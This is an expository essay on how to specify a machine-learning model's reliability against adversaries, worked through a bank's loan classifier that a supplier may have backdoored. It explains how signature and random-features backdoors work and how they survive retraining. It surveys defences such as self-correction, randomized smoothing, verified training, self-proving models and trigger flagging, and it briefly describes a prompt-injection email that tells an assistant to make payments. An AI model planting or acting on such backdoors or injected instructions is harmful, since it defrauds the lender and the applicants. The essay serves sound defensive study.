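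Suppose instead that an employee posts Snoogle's signing key online on a Monday. By the average account, applied to last year's applicants, the classifier is still good. That verdict will change once altered applications arrive, but by then the bank will have paid out some of the loans. By the worst-case account, the classifier was already bad, so the leak gives the bank no new reason to act. Only the findable-input account reflects the fact that anyone can now use an exploit that only a few people could use before, and the bank should therefore stop using the classifier that day.

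No employee would need to leak the key to the identity-checking model's backdoor, because anyone with both a photograph and its altered version could work it out, as in the random-features construction.

One benefit of publishing the key is that the bank can use it to alter its own test applications and count how many decisions flip. This makes it easy to measure a fault that no test could find before.

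### A key that only proves ownership

A trainer might plant a backdoor only to prove who made the model, by revealing the key. Anyone can then run the model on the key and on a list of zeros, and see that the outputs are nearly the same. This check takes two queries and no access to the weights, but it makes the key public. To avoid this, the trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a way of convincing someone that one knows a secret without revealing it. Such proofs are often too slow to be practical, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect them to work efficiently here because the check is so simple.

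Suppose the trainer does this and does not want to use the key for anything else. The officer's argument requires a motive as well as a key, so it does not apply. Under the findable-input account, the model still counts as bad against the trainer, who could produce altered photographs at any time. This seems unfair to someone who only wanted to protect their work.

Philip Pettit's work on love, honesty and respect offers a reason to keep the harsh verdict. In his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, he argued that these goods require people to treat us well across many possible situations, not only the one that occurs. In *Restating the claims*, he explains why improbable situations matter. We want good odds against natural dangers, so we are happy with a vaccine that makes illness less likely. But when someone else's free choice decides whether we come to harm, we want security, meaning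 protection even in improbable scenarios. For Pettit, this is why we welcome the law's protection "even when others are perfectly good-willed towards us".

On this view, a 1% chance that poor lighting ruins the results is not the same as a 1% chance that the trainer becomes dishonest. The bank depends on the goodwill of the trainer and of whoever buys the trainer's company. Paul Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, distinguishes reducing the probability of harm from reducing one's vulnerability to it. People who are merely unlikely to harm us still have full control over whether they do.

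Hurley doubts that dependable good treatment is all we value in these relationships. If a stranger were conditioned to favour him in every situation, perhaps more reliably than his friends do, Hurley still would not have gained a friend. This argument is persuasive about friendship, but a bank would be content with any arrangement that dependably stopped the trainer from using the key.

The bank may not need that much security. It can insure against fraud, and it already relies on locksmiths and software suppliers who could betray it, so it may reasonably accept a small risk. Pettit's argument seems stronger for the bank's customers. Someone who could use a key to turn an honest applicant's approval into a refusal would have power over the applicant's life, and the applicant cannot insure against this or choose another classifier.

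### Attacks as evidence in science

Under both the average and findable-input accounts, an astronomer who uses a model to measure stars could ignore adversarial examples, because nobody is trying to fool the model. The physicist David Hogg disagrees. In a 2022 blog post, *epistemology and adversarial attacks*, he wrote that a successful attack "completely invalidates" a machine learning method in many contexts in natural science, because it shows that the model isn't doing what scientists expect. For Hogg, the attack is evidence of how the model works even if nobody would ever carry it out.

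Scientists expect more of a model than accurate predictions. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, point out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted new observations of the planets as accurately as Kepler's did. Scientists preferred Kepler's because it fitted other ideas of the period, especially that the planets go round the Sun. In machine learning, by contrast, the main standard is performance on held-out data. Hogg and Villar observe that most practitioners do not see adversarial attacks as a sign that their methods are wrong, and typically respond by adding data.

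This later paper is milder than the blog post. Hogg and Villar accept machine learning where scientists need a result but don't have to understand it, such as modeling the quirks of an instrument or deciding in a fraction of a second which particle collisions to record.

One reply is that a model may be relying on something real that people don't recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the features of the data that make deep networks easy to fool, which researchers describe as "incomprehensible to humans". It compares them to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why we expect some patterns in past evidence to continue but not others that fit the evidence equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine expected mature sciences to replace our intuitive sense of which things are alike with whatever categories appear in their most successful theories.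 If Quine was right, a feature that seems strange to us might still deserve a place in science.

That reply is somewhat convincing when the feature keeps predicting well in new settings, but less so when an attacker can change the model's answer by altering a few pixels of an image. The star has not changed, so the model must be responding partly to something else.

Hogg's inference works better for accidental weaknesses than for planted ones. Triggering a signature backdoor in the astronomer's model shows that someone added a signature check, but it reveals very little about the rest of the network, which may measure stars well. For accidental weaknesses, Hogg's standard differs from the findable-input account, because keeping the failing inputs secret would make the model safer to use but no less doubtful as science. Hogg's standard does not directly apply to the bank's classifier, since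 the bank wants correct decisions, not a theory of why people repay.

### Blaming the seller

The manager could accept all this and still say that the classifier is fine and Snoogle is crooked. Someone who sells a used car and secretly keeps a spare key has behaved badly, but the car drives as well as before. The case of the two identical models seems to support this view, since only their makers differ.

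This view usefully directs the bank's attention to who trained the classifier, who supplied the random numbers and who has had access to a key. If the backdoor leaves no trace in the weights, the bank can learn more from these facts than from inspecting the model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. In practice, a bank deciding whether to buy a classifier therefore has to consider whether it trusts the seller.

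But the comparison with the car is imperfect, because the car's buyer can change the locks and keep driving it. The weakness in the classifier is part of how it turns applications into decisions. Firing Snoogle would not remove the weakness, and the bank might have to alter or replace the classifier.

The bank would also lose a simple ground for complaint. Suppose its contract lets it return any classifier that isn't good, and both sides agree that a backdoor doesn't affect a classifier's quality. When altered applications are approved, Snoogle can point out that the classifier still meets the promised error rate on unaltered ones. The bank would then have to prove that Snoogle planted the backdoor or kept a key, and the classifier may contain no detectable evidence of either. If exploits count as defects, the bank only has to produce applications that make the classifier fail in the way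 the contract rules out.

Sometimes there is no guilty seller. An honest dealer might buy Snoogle's classifier and resell it without knowing about the backdoor, or Snoogle might go out of business while its former staff still have the key. The weakness might also have arisen by accident during training. A bank that judged only the sellers would rate two honest companies' classifiers the same, even if nobody could fool one and any applicant could fool the other by changing "small business" to "debt consolidation".

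## Guarantees that do not require finding the exploit

A bank that doesn't trust its supplier may still be able to use the supplier's classifier safely, even though no practical test can show whether it has a backdoor. The bank can't rely on training the classifier a little more to disrupt any backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that backdoors based on signatures can survive such training.

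*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more reliable method for some tasks. The method works out the answer to one question from the model's answers to other questions, using a pattern in the true answers, which the attacker does not control. It does this without looking for a backdoor. The paper compares the method to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

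### Answering one question by asking two others

The simplest case is when the correct answers $f$ are linear, meaning that $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. Suppose each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and all sums wrap around, so that 100 + 1 is 0. Snoogle supplies a model $M$ that is wrong on 1% of all inputs. Snoogle can choose which inputs these are, and they include a trigger $x$.

Instead of asking the model about $x$, the bank draws an input $r$ at random and returns

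$$M(x + r) - M(r)$$

Suppose the correct output is three times the first number plus five times the second, modulo 101, and the trigger is (10, 20). The correct answer for the trigger is 130, which wraps around to 29, but the model answers 0. The bank randomly draws (40, 90) and adds it to the trigger, which gives (50, 9). The model answers 94 for (50, 9) and 65 for (40, 90). The difference is 29, so the bank gets the correct answer without running the model on the trigger.

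This fails only if the model is wrong about $x + r$ or about $r$. Since $r$ is equally likely to be any input, so is $x + r$, whatever $x$ is. The model is therefore wrong about each of them with a probability of 1%, and

$$\Pr_r\big[M(x+r) - M(r) \ne f(x)\big] \le 1\% + 1\% = 2\%$$

The bound holds for every $x$, including the trigger. The two questions are related, but adding the two probabilities is still valid.

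The bank can lower the risk by repeating the procedure with fresh random draws and taking the most common result.

| Random draws | Questions put to the model | Chance of a wrong majority, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 6 | about 1 in 840 |
| 5 | 10 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 11 | 22 | about 1 in 37 million |

Computer scientists devised this technique in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. It makes an ordinary accuracy test much more useful, because all the bank now needs to know about the model is that it errs on about 1% of random inputs. A test can confirm that, even though it can't rule out a trigger.

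The calculation assumes that the model is a fixed function. If Snoogle ran the model on its own servers and saw both questions, it could subtract one from the other, recognise the trigger and change the answers. The bank should therefore run its own copy of the model.

### Wider classes, and what they require

Incomes and loan amounts don't wrap around, so if incomes range from 0 to 100,000 and an applicant earns 90,000, adding a random income will usually give a number outside the range, where the model's accuracy is unknown. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by drawing two random points on a straight line with $x$, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the permitted region. They then extend the line through the model's two answers to get an answer at $x$.

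Choosing the points evenly along the line would be a mistake. In a 100-dimensional ball, only $2^{-100}$ of the volume is within half the radius of the centre, so a uniformly random point is almost always near the surface. If $x$ is at the centre, the two points must usually be far from it, and extending a line that far magnifies small errors. For a form with $n$ entries, the theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of the linear truth only if the model is usually within $\delta/20n$ of it. With ten entries, a bank that wants answers accurate to within $1,000 needs a model that is usually accurate to within $5. But the method needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the length of the form.

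Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomials, which can include squares and products of entries, but the errors grow much faster. With ten entries and squared terms, the constants in their proof require the model to be about 41 million times as accurate as the final answer. They also show that some such growth is unavoidable for a closely related task.

The other main result covers yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to the bank's problem. If each entry on a form is coded as +1 or −1, any decision rule is a weighted sum of products of entries. The result applies if none of the nonzero weights is too small. Short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few entries qualify. The method queries the model to find out which products matter. If the model is sufficiently accurate, the queries identify all of them, however Snoogle chose its mistakes. The bank then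 estimates the weights from its own trusted data and builds a new classifier, which is practically the same whichever model Snoogle supplied.

The theorem's standard for "sufficiently accurate" is strict. For a rule that depends on three entries, it allows the model an error rate of about 0.04%, while the bank's classifier has an error rate of 5%. The true outcomes must also follow the rule that closely, and every combination of entries must be equally common, but loan applications meet neither condition.

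The right answers must follow some pattern. Otherwise, the model's answers to other questions would carry no information about $x$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do not know which patterns are necessary and sufficient, so they treat the pattern as a security assumption about the world. Alam and Saalmann's notes from an MIT lecture, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

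The guarantee is that the answer will be close to what a clean model would have given, meaning one defined without reference to Snoogle's model. If the truth is only approximately linear, a customer who is an exception to the line may still get a wrong answer, but Snoogle can't choose which customer that is.

### Noise on the input

The bank could instead make many copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and take the most common decision. Researchers call this randomized smoothing. It requires no pattern across the whole population, and it comes with a guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier makes the same decision on a share $p$ of all noisy copies, then the smoothed decision stays the same under any change smaller than

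$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left.

Suppose the bank adds noise only to the requested amount, with a standard deviation of $100. If the classifier refuses 99% of the noisy copies of a request for 15,000, then $R$ is about $233, and a request for 15,037 will also be refused. If it refuses only 60% of them, $R$ is about $25, and the guarantee does not cover 15,037. The bank should use a cautious estimate of $p$, because it can test only a finite number of copies.

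A specification could then guarantee that changing the amount by less than $233 would not alter the decision on this application. This guarantee is useful only if the bank knows how large a change the adversary can make. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer who knows what noise the bank will add can design the backdoor to need a larger change or a different type of change. Adding more noise protects against larger changes, but it also blurs the differences between honest applicants, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

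A stable decision can also be wrong. Snoogle could build a classifier that approves one customer's form and every form that resembles it. The classifier would approve nearly all the noisy copies of that form, so $R$ would be large. Its overall accuracy would hardly change, because few other people fill in such forms. Adding noise only produces queries close to $x$, where every output may be corrupt. The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues resists this attack because it queries the model on inputs from the whole population, where Snoogle must keep mistakes rare.

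### Proof of honest training

Verified training is meant to prevent the supplier from planting the backdoor. The supplier attaches a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. With the right kind of proof, the bank can check this quickly without repeating the training, and the supplier need not reveal its secrets.

The proof has to cover the random numbers too, because Snoogle can plant the random-features backdoor by tampering with them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together using a method that works if at least one server is honest.

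With such a proof, a specification can require that the model was trained by a given procedure, on given data, with random numbers that the supplier did not choose. This would exclude backdoors that depend on departing from the procedure, but not poisoned data, since a supplier can follow the procedure exactly on loan records it has falsified. Nor would it remove accidental weaknesses, such as the one that let a man get a loan by changing "small business" to "debt consolidation".

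Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and Alam and Saalmann consider the cryptography impractical for today's large models. Better technology may reduce the computation needed. The bank must also know which training procedure to ask for, which is a harder problem. Verified training suits a customer who needs only computing power, but many customers also hire a supplier for its expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

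### Answers that come with a proof

A model can also prove something about each answer it gives. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to convince a verifier, a simple program that people write by hand and can analyse. The model gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the verifier may ask follow-up questions, and then it accepts or rejects. The essential property is soundness. For every question, every wrong answer and every model, however powerful,

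$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } y] \le s$$

where $s$ is a small number that the verifier's designers can prove. The bound does not depend on who trained the model or on whether it has a backdoor.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors, for which $s$ is zero. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a proof consists of two whole numbers, −1 and 3, because $84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6$. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If a model claimed that the answer was 3, it could not give a valid proof, because every such combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

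Amit and colleagues trained small language models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and the intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

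The last model gave a correct answer but failed to prove it in about 2.6% of cases, and gave a wrong answer in 1.4%. A user who acts only on proved answers would discard both groups and never act on a wrong answer. The share of answers with proofs is an average over inputs, so it could be zero for some of them. Someone with a backdoor key might therefore stop a model from proving a correct answer, but could not get a wrong one accepted.

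Each task needs its own verifier and, in these experiments, its own trained model. The larger obstacle is that many tasks have no answer that anyone could prove when the model gives it. For example, whether a florist will repay a loan depends on the next three years, so no one can prove the answer from her application. The method suits problems with an exact answer, and models that write mathematical proofs for a computer to check already fit the definition.

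Since 2024, other researchers have widely used automatic checks as rewards in training large language models, including for medical reasoning and robotics. This can make a model more accurate on average, but guaranteeing a single answer requires running a sound verifier on it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers human checkers who make mistakes. It distinguishes limits on false acceptance that hold for every strategy a model might use from those that hold only on average over tasks. A reviewer who accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers may accept far more from a model that is good at persuading reviewers.

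### Flagging a suspicious input

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise an input that activates one, because the input itself is a clue. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives some theoretical support for waiting until the input arrives. It proves that a defence that does extra computation at that point can be stronger than any fixed model, though the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and concerns adversarial examples, not planted backdoors.

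Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study flagging as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a population and an honest classifier from some class of classifiers.
2. Chance picks a trigger from the population.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier from the same class. It must disagree with the first on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the population.
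4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can examine every weight. With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always be right if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way.

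To check a suspicious input, the defender predicts its answer from a small sample of the classifier's answers to random inputs. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender repeats this with many separate samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the classifier's answer. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the proof implies that the defence raises false alarms on at most about 1% of honest inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers.

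The general version of this defence takes far too long to run. If a class of classifiers can be learned efficiently from examples, it also has an efficient defence. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble such a circuit so that the trigger looks like any other input.

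Decision trees allow a much faster check. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 tests deep covers about one input in a million. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs such a deep leaf, while a tree of moderate size without an exploit rarely sends a random input to one. So the defender only has to count the tests an input goes through and flag the input if there are too many.

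In this game the attacker can't choose the trigger. Without that rule, the honest and altered classifiers could swap roles and no defender could tell them apart. But Snoogle chooses its customers' altered applications, and an application containing a signature is not a random draw from the bank's applicants. The positive results therefore don't cover Snoogle's service. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do the opposite and let the attacker pick the input but not the population.

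Where flagging works, a specification can set maximum rates for missed triggers and false alarms. With the figures above, a bank that received 10,000 honest applications might have to send 100 of them to its staff.

### Three promises in order of strength

Only some of these methods guarantee correct answers. Of the others, noise makes a decision stable, verified training establishes how a model was trained, and flagging raises an alarm. The correctness guarantees differ mainly in what they average over, which matters most when someone submits the same trigger repeatedly.

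| Promise | Formal statement | One trigger, submitted 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | $\Pr_{x}[\text{wrong on } x] \le \varepsilon$ for $x$ drawn from the population | All 100 answers may be wrong |
| Right on each input with high probability | For every $x$, $\Pr_r[\text{wrong on } x] \le \delta$ over the defender's random draws | With $\delta = 2\%$, about two wrong answers at most, on average |
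| Right whenever a proof is given | For every $x$ and every wrong $y$, $\Pr[\text{accept } y] \le s$ | With $s = 0$, the verifier accepts no wrong answer, but all 100 may lack a proof |

An ordinary test can support the first promise. The second requires the correct answers to follow a known pattern, and the third requires a sound verifier but no assumption about the population. The third protects most strongly against wrong answers, but a model that never proved anything would satisfy it. A buyer should therefore also ask for a minimum share of proved answers. That share is again an average over a named population.

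The bank can currently get only the first promise for predicting who will repay. It could get the third for parts of the job that have exact answers, such as adding up an applicant's debts or checking that an application meets the bank's written lending rules.

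## What makers state now, and what a full specification would say

The bank can do little with a promise of average accuracy unless it knows which people and conditions the average covers. Makers already publish several kinds of document with some of this information. They are most likely to leave out a description of the adversary, usually because nobody asked for one.

### Model cards and system cards

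The best-known form of documentation is the model card, a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it after a series of failures that people discovered only once models were in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

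The card's nine sections cover much of the blank specification. The maker names the intended uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope. The results should include confidence intervals and show how performance varies between groups of people, including combinations of groups. In one worked example, when a classifier detected a smile, it was much more likely to be wrong if the person was an older man. The card also covers conditions of use, including instruments, such as the camera and lens, and surroundings, such as light and humidity.

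The card has no counterpart for two gaps in the blank specification, the threshold and the adversary. Its entry for "decision thresholds" covers the scores at which the model switches from one answer to another, but the maker need not say what error rate would be too high. The second worked example is a card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. People who post insults have an obvious reason to disguise them, but this card considers only whether the classifier treats comments unfairly when they mention groups such as gay people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adversarial testing as a separate tool alongside the cards. They also concede that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, so they did not intend it as protection against a company like Snoogle.

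Developers of large language models publish longer documents called system cards, such as those in which Anthropic reports how often its models suspect they are being tested. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) compares several kinds of documentation and describes system cards as mostly qualitative accounts of possible harms and the developer's response to them. Some of those harms come from deliberate misuse, so a system card is a natural place to describe an adversary. But a system card can discuss misuse without stating what the attacker knows or can do, which a threat model must include.

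### The label on a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The rule in eCFR requires the maker's summary to state the intended use and describe in general terms the diseases or conditions the device addresses. The summary must describe the patient population only "where appropriate".

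The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) would go much further. It is a nonbinding draft, and a guide from February 2026 or later by Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, still calls it a draft. It recommends that labels give the source and size of the test data, how the maker decided which answers were right, and all known limitations. It also recommends giving results by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment. Epic and the University of Michigan got different results for Epic's sepsis model partly because they defined sepsis differently, so a label explaining how Epic decided which answers were right would have been useful to hospitals that bought the model.

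The draft's list for labels includes nothing about attackers. The FDA covers cybersecurity elsewhere in the application, and Blue Goat Cyber mentions a threat model among the documents a maker prepares. The regulator may therefore receive information about possible attackers that the hospital never sees.

### Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, includes systems that evaluate people's credit in this class, so the bank's classifier would very probably count.

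*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, lists what the provider (the Act's word for the maker) must put in the instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They need to cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

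*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It comes closer than the other forms to naming an adversary. Systems must resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, and the article mentions poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. But the provider doesn't have to say what an attacker knows or how much of an input they can change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define these three terms. A provider could therefore test a classifier only on changes it withstands and still call it robust.

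The phrase "third parties" fits the man who buys an approval better than it fits Snoogle, the provider. Article 13 does apply to Snoogle and, read literally, would oblige it to disclose the backdoor, since the company knows of a circumstance that affects the classifier's accuracy. A dishonest provider would break this rule, and the bank could not discover the breach by testing.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services,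 a category that includes lending, among the fields with the earlier date.

### How much makers disclose

Makers report scores more often than limits on use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% named any out-of-scope uses. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues, which found that the evaluation and limitations sections of cards were often missing or incomplete. Both findings can be true because a card can give a score without explaining how it was obtained. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß and Butzke, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with practice and found that makers mostly stress capability and reliability while neglecting fairness and explainability. It covered only ten cards, too few to estimate how common this is.

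A completed entry can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence of a significant gap between the performance providers claim and the performance independent users get.

Researchers have studied medical devices more thoroughly, because the FDA publishes a summary for each one. Three audits appeared in 2025: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues); *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues); and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues). The percentages in the table are shares of all the devices in each audit.

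| Audit | Devices | Who was in the study | Subgroups | Limits and risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared up to July 2023 | Demographic characteristics: 4.5% | Separate results for any subgroup: 8.7% | Risks to health: 6.1% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, listed up to August 2024 | Not counted separately | Information by sex: 16.1%; by age: 13.0% | Not counted |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, all from 2024 | Sex: 43.5%; race or ethnicity: 15.5% | Not counted | Any mention of cybersecurity: 54.2% |

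The audits used different definitions, so the rows don't form a trend. Two of the audits contain better evidence of improvement. Almarie and colleagues compare their 15.5% for race or ethnicity with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices from 1995 to 2023. Lin and colleagues found separate subgroup results for 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, up from 2.5% of those cleared earlier, but the share reporting safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

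In Windecker and colleagues' audit, only 505 of the 903 summaries reported a clinical study. Even when makers give results, the studies may be too small to support claims about subgroups. Fewer than half the summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave a sample size, and the median was 300. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points either way for a test on 300 patients, and 17.5 points for a subgroup of 60.

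Published validation studies have the same weakness. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 studies of radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 83 gave results for any such group. Few studies check whether devices achieve their final purpose. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that, for 1,357 cleared devices, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found just three studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

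Lui and Wang (2026) warn in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* against reading too much into audits of these summaries, because makers send the FDA more than it publishes. A gap in a summary therefore does not prove that nobody examined the matter. That is reassuring about the FDA's review, but a hospital choosing between two devices can see only the public information.

None of these audits counted how many documents name an adversary. The closest figure is the 54.2% for cybersecurity, but a summary could count toward that with one sentence about encrypted data.

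### The loan classifier, line by line

A complete specification does not have to be much longer than a model card. The table gives one for the bank's classifier. The figures are invented, but a real lender's could look similar.

| Line | Entry | How anyone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide on unsecured personal loans of $1,000 to $40,000. An approval is right if the borrower repays in full within 36 months. Not for mortgages or business loans. | The bank chooses this |
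| Population | Adults who apply directly to the bank during 2027, about 60,000 people, of whom 12% are self-employed | **No test** in advance |
| Test data | 10,000 loans that the bank granted in 2021 and 2022, none of which Snoogle used in training | Bank's records for the loans, **maker's records** for the training |
| Conditions of use | Version 3.2, on the bank's computers. One application per person every 30 days. Staff check income against payslips. | **Buyer can test** |
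| Same behaviour when tested | Each month the bank resubmits 1,000 live applications as a test and gets the same decisions | **Buyer can test** |
| Adversary: none | At most 7% of decisions are wrong (test result 5.0%), and at most 4% are wrongful approvals (2.0%). Among the self-employed, at most 12% are wrong (7.0%). | **Buyer can test** |
| Adversary: an applicant without a key | May choose any of 12 stated loan purposes and change the amount by up to $50. At most 6% of decisions are wrongful approvals (4.0%). | **Buyer can test** |
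| Adversary: a thief with a copy of the weights | No claim | Attacks could only reveal weaknesses |
| Adversary: Snoogle, or anyone it helps | Snoogle declares that it planted no backdoor and holds no key | **No test**; maker's records give some support |
| Training | 400,000 loans from three lenders, 2015 to 2020. The bank supplied the random numbers. Nine named people had access. | **Maker's records** |
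| Confidence | 95% that all four error rates are below their limits, for people like those in the test | Follows from the size of the test |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or earlier if unemployment passes 8% | **Buyer can test** |

The limits allow for chance variation in the results. For four claims made at once, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points for the 10,000 loans and 4.6 points for the 1,200 that went to self-employed people. Adding these margins to the results gives 6.6%, 3.6%, 11.6% and 5.6%, each below its limit.

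No test can confirm the line on population in advance, because the people who will apply in 2027 have not applied yet. The bank can only check it as their applications arrive.

The line about applicants without a key is unusually easy to test. A search for attacks normally gives only a lower bound on the robust error, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Here each applicant has only 1,212 possible forms, from 101 amounts and 12 purposes. Trying them all for 10,000 loans would take about 12 million decisions, or under three and a half hours at 1,000 a second, and would give the bank the exact robust error on its test loans.

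This test would catch the backdoor in the story, where asking for an extra $37 is enough. If 8% of the test loans had ended in default, the bank would find a way to get them all approved, and the result would be 8% instead of 4%. The test would not catch a backdoor that requires a real signature, which takes about 154 digits. An applicant could spread those digits over entries that nobody checks, such as an email address and a job description. The bank could make this harder by not giving the classifier those entries.

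The line about Snoogle has to stay a declaration. The bank supplied the random numbers, so Snoogle could not tamper with them before training, but the bank would need a proof of training to know that Snoogle used them. The declaration is still useful because, if it is false, the bank has something definite to complain about. The line about the thief is also useful, because a bank that reads "no claim" knows to guard the weights, while a bank that sees a blank might assume the classifier is safe if they leak.

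### Models with many purposes

Nobody could fill in this table for a chatbot that people use to draft letters, write programs and ask about their symptoms. It has no single purpose, its population of inputs is whatever people type, and the seriousness of a mistake depends on the task, since a wrong dose matters more than a flaw in a poem. Mitchell and colleagues let makers describe intended uses as broadly as they like, but a use as broad as "answering questions" can't be tested.

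Makers and buyers can instead make claims separately for each use. Regulators already divide products this way. The FDA defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, and one device may have several. The EU's high-risk list is also divided by area of use, such as employment and education. If the bank used a language model to decide on loans, it could keep most of the lines above and add the exact instructions it gives the model.

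*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes a suitable format for such claims, the "Fairness Card", which documents an evaluation instead of a model. Each card records the prompt families, the settings, how much results vary between random runs, how often the model refuses, and who or what scored the answers. One of the two sample cards covers a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. A card cannot show that a model is fair in general, but other researchers could use it to repeat the evaluation and compare results.

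Claims of this kind leave most uses uncovered. Even if a maker tests 200 uses, customers will soon think of others. The maker should enter "no claim" for those, though customers will probably assume from 200 good results that the model will work for them too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes a proposal by Tan and colleagues to attach a description of each model's capabilities, derived from its behaviour, so that software can match models to tasks. This could help a buyer find a suitable model, but behaviour on ordinary inputs would not reveal a planted trigger.

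Uses can also interact. A model may summarise emails well and make payments correctly, but someone could send an email with hidden instructions to pay the sender. Separate specifications for the two tasks would not cover this attack, so a company that combines the tasks needs a specification for the combination that treats the email's sender as an adversary.

Other lines of the specification are the same for every use. A language model uses the same weights whether it is writing a poem or judging a loan, so its developer can state once how it trained the model, where the data and random numbers came from, and who had access. Customers cannot work out these facts themselves, even if they know their own use well.

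## Who should have to state the population and conditions

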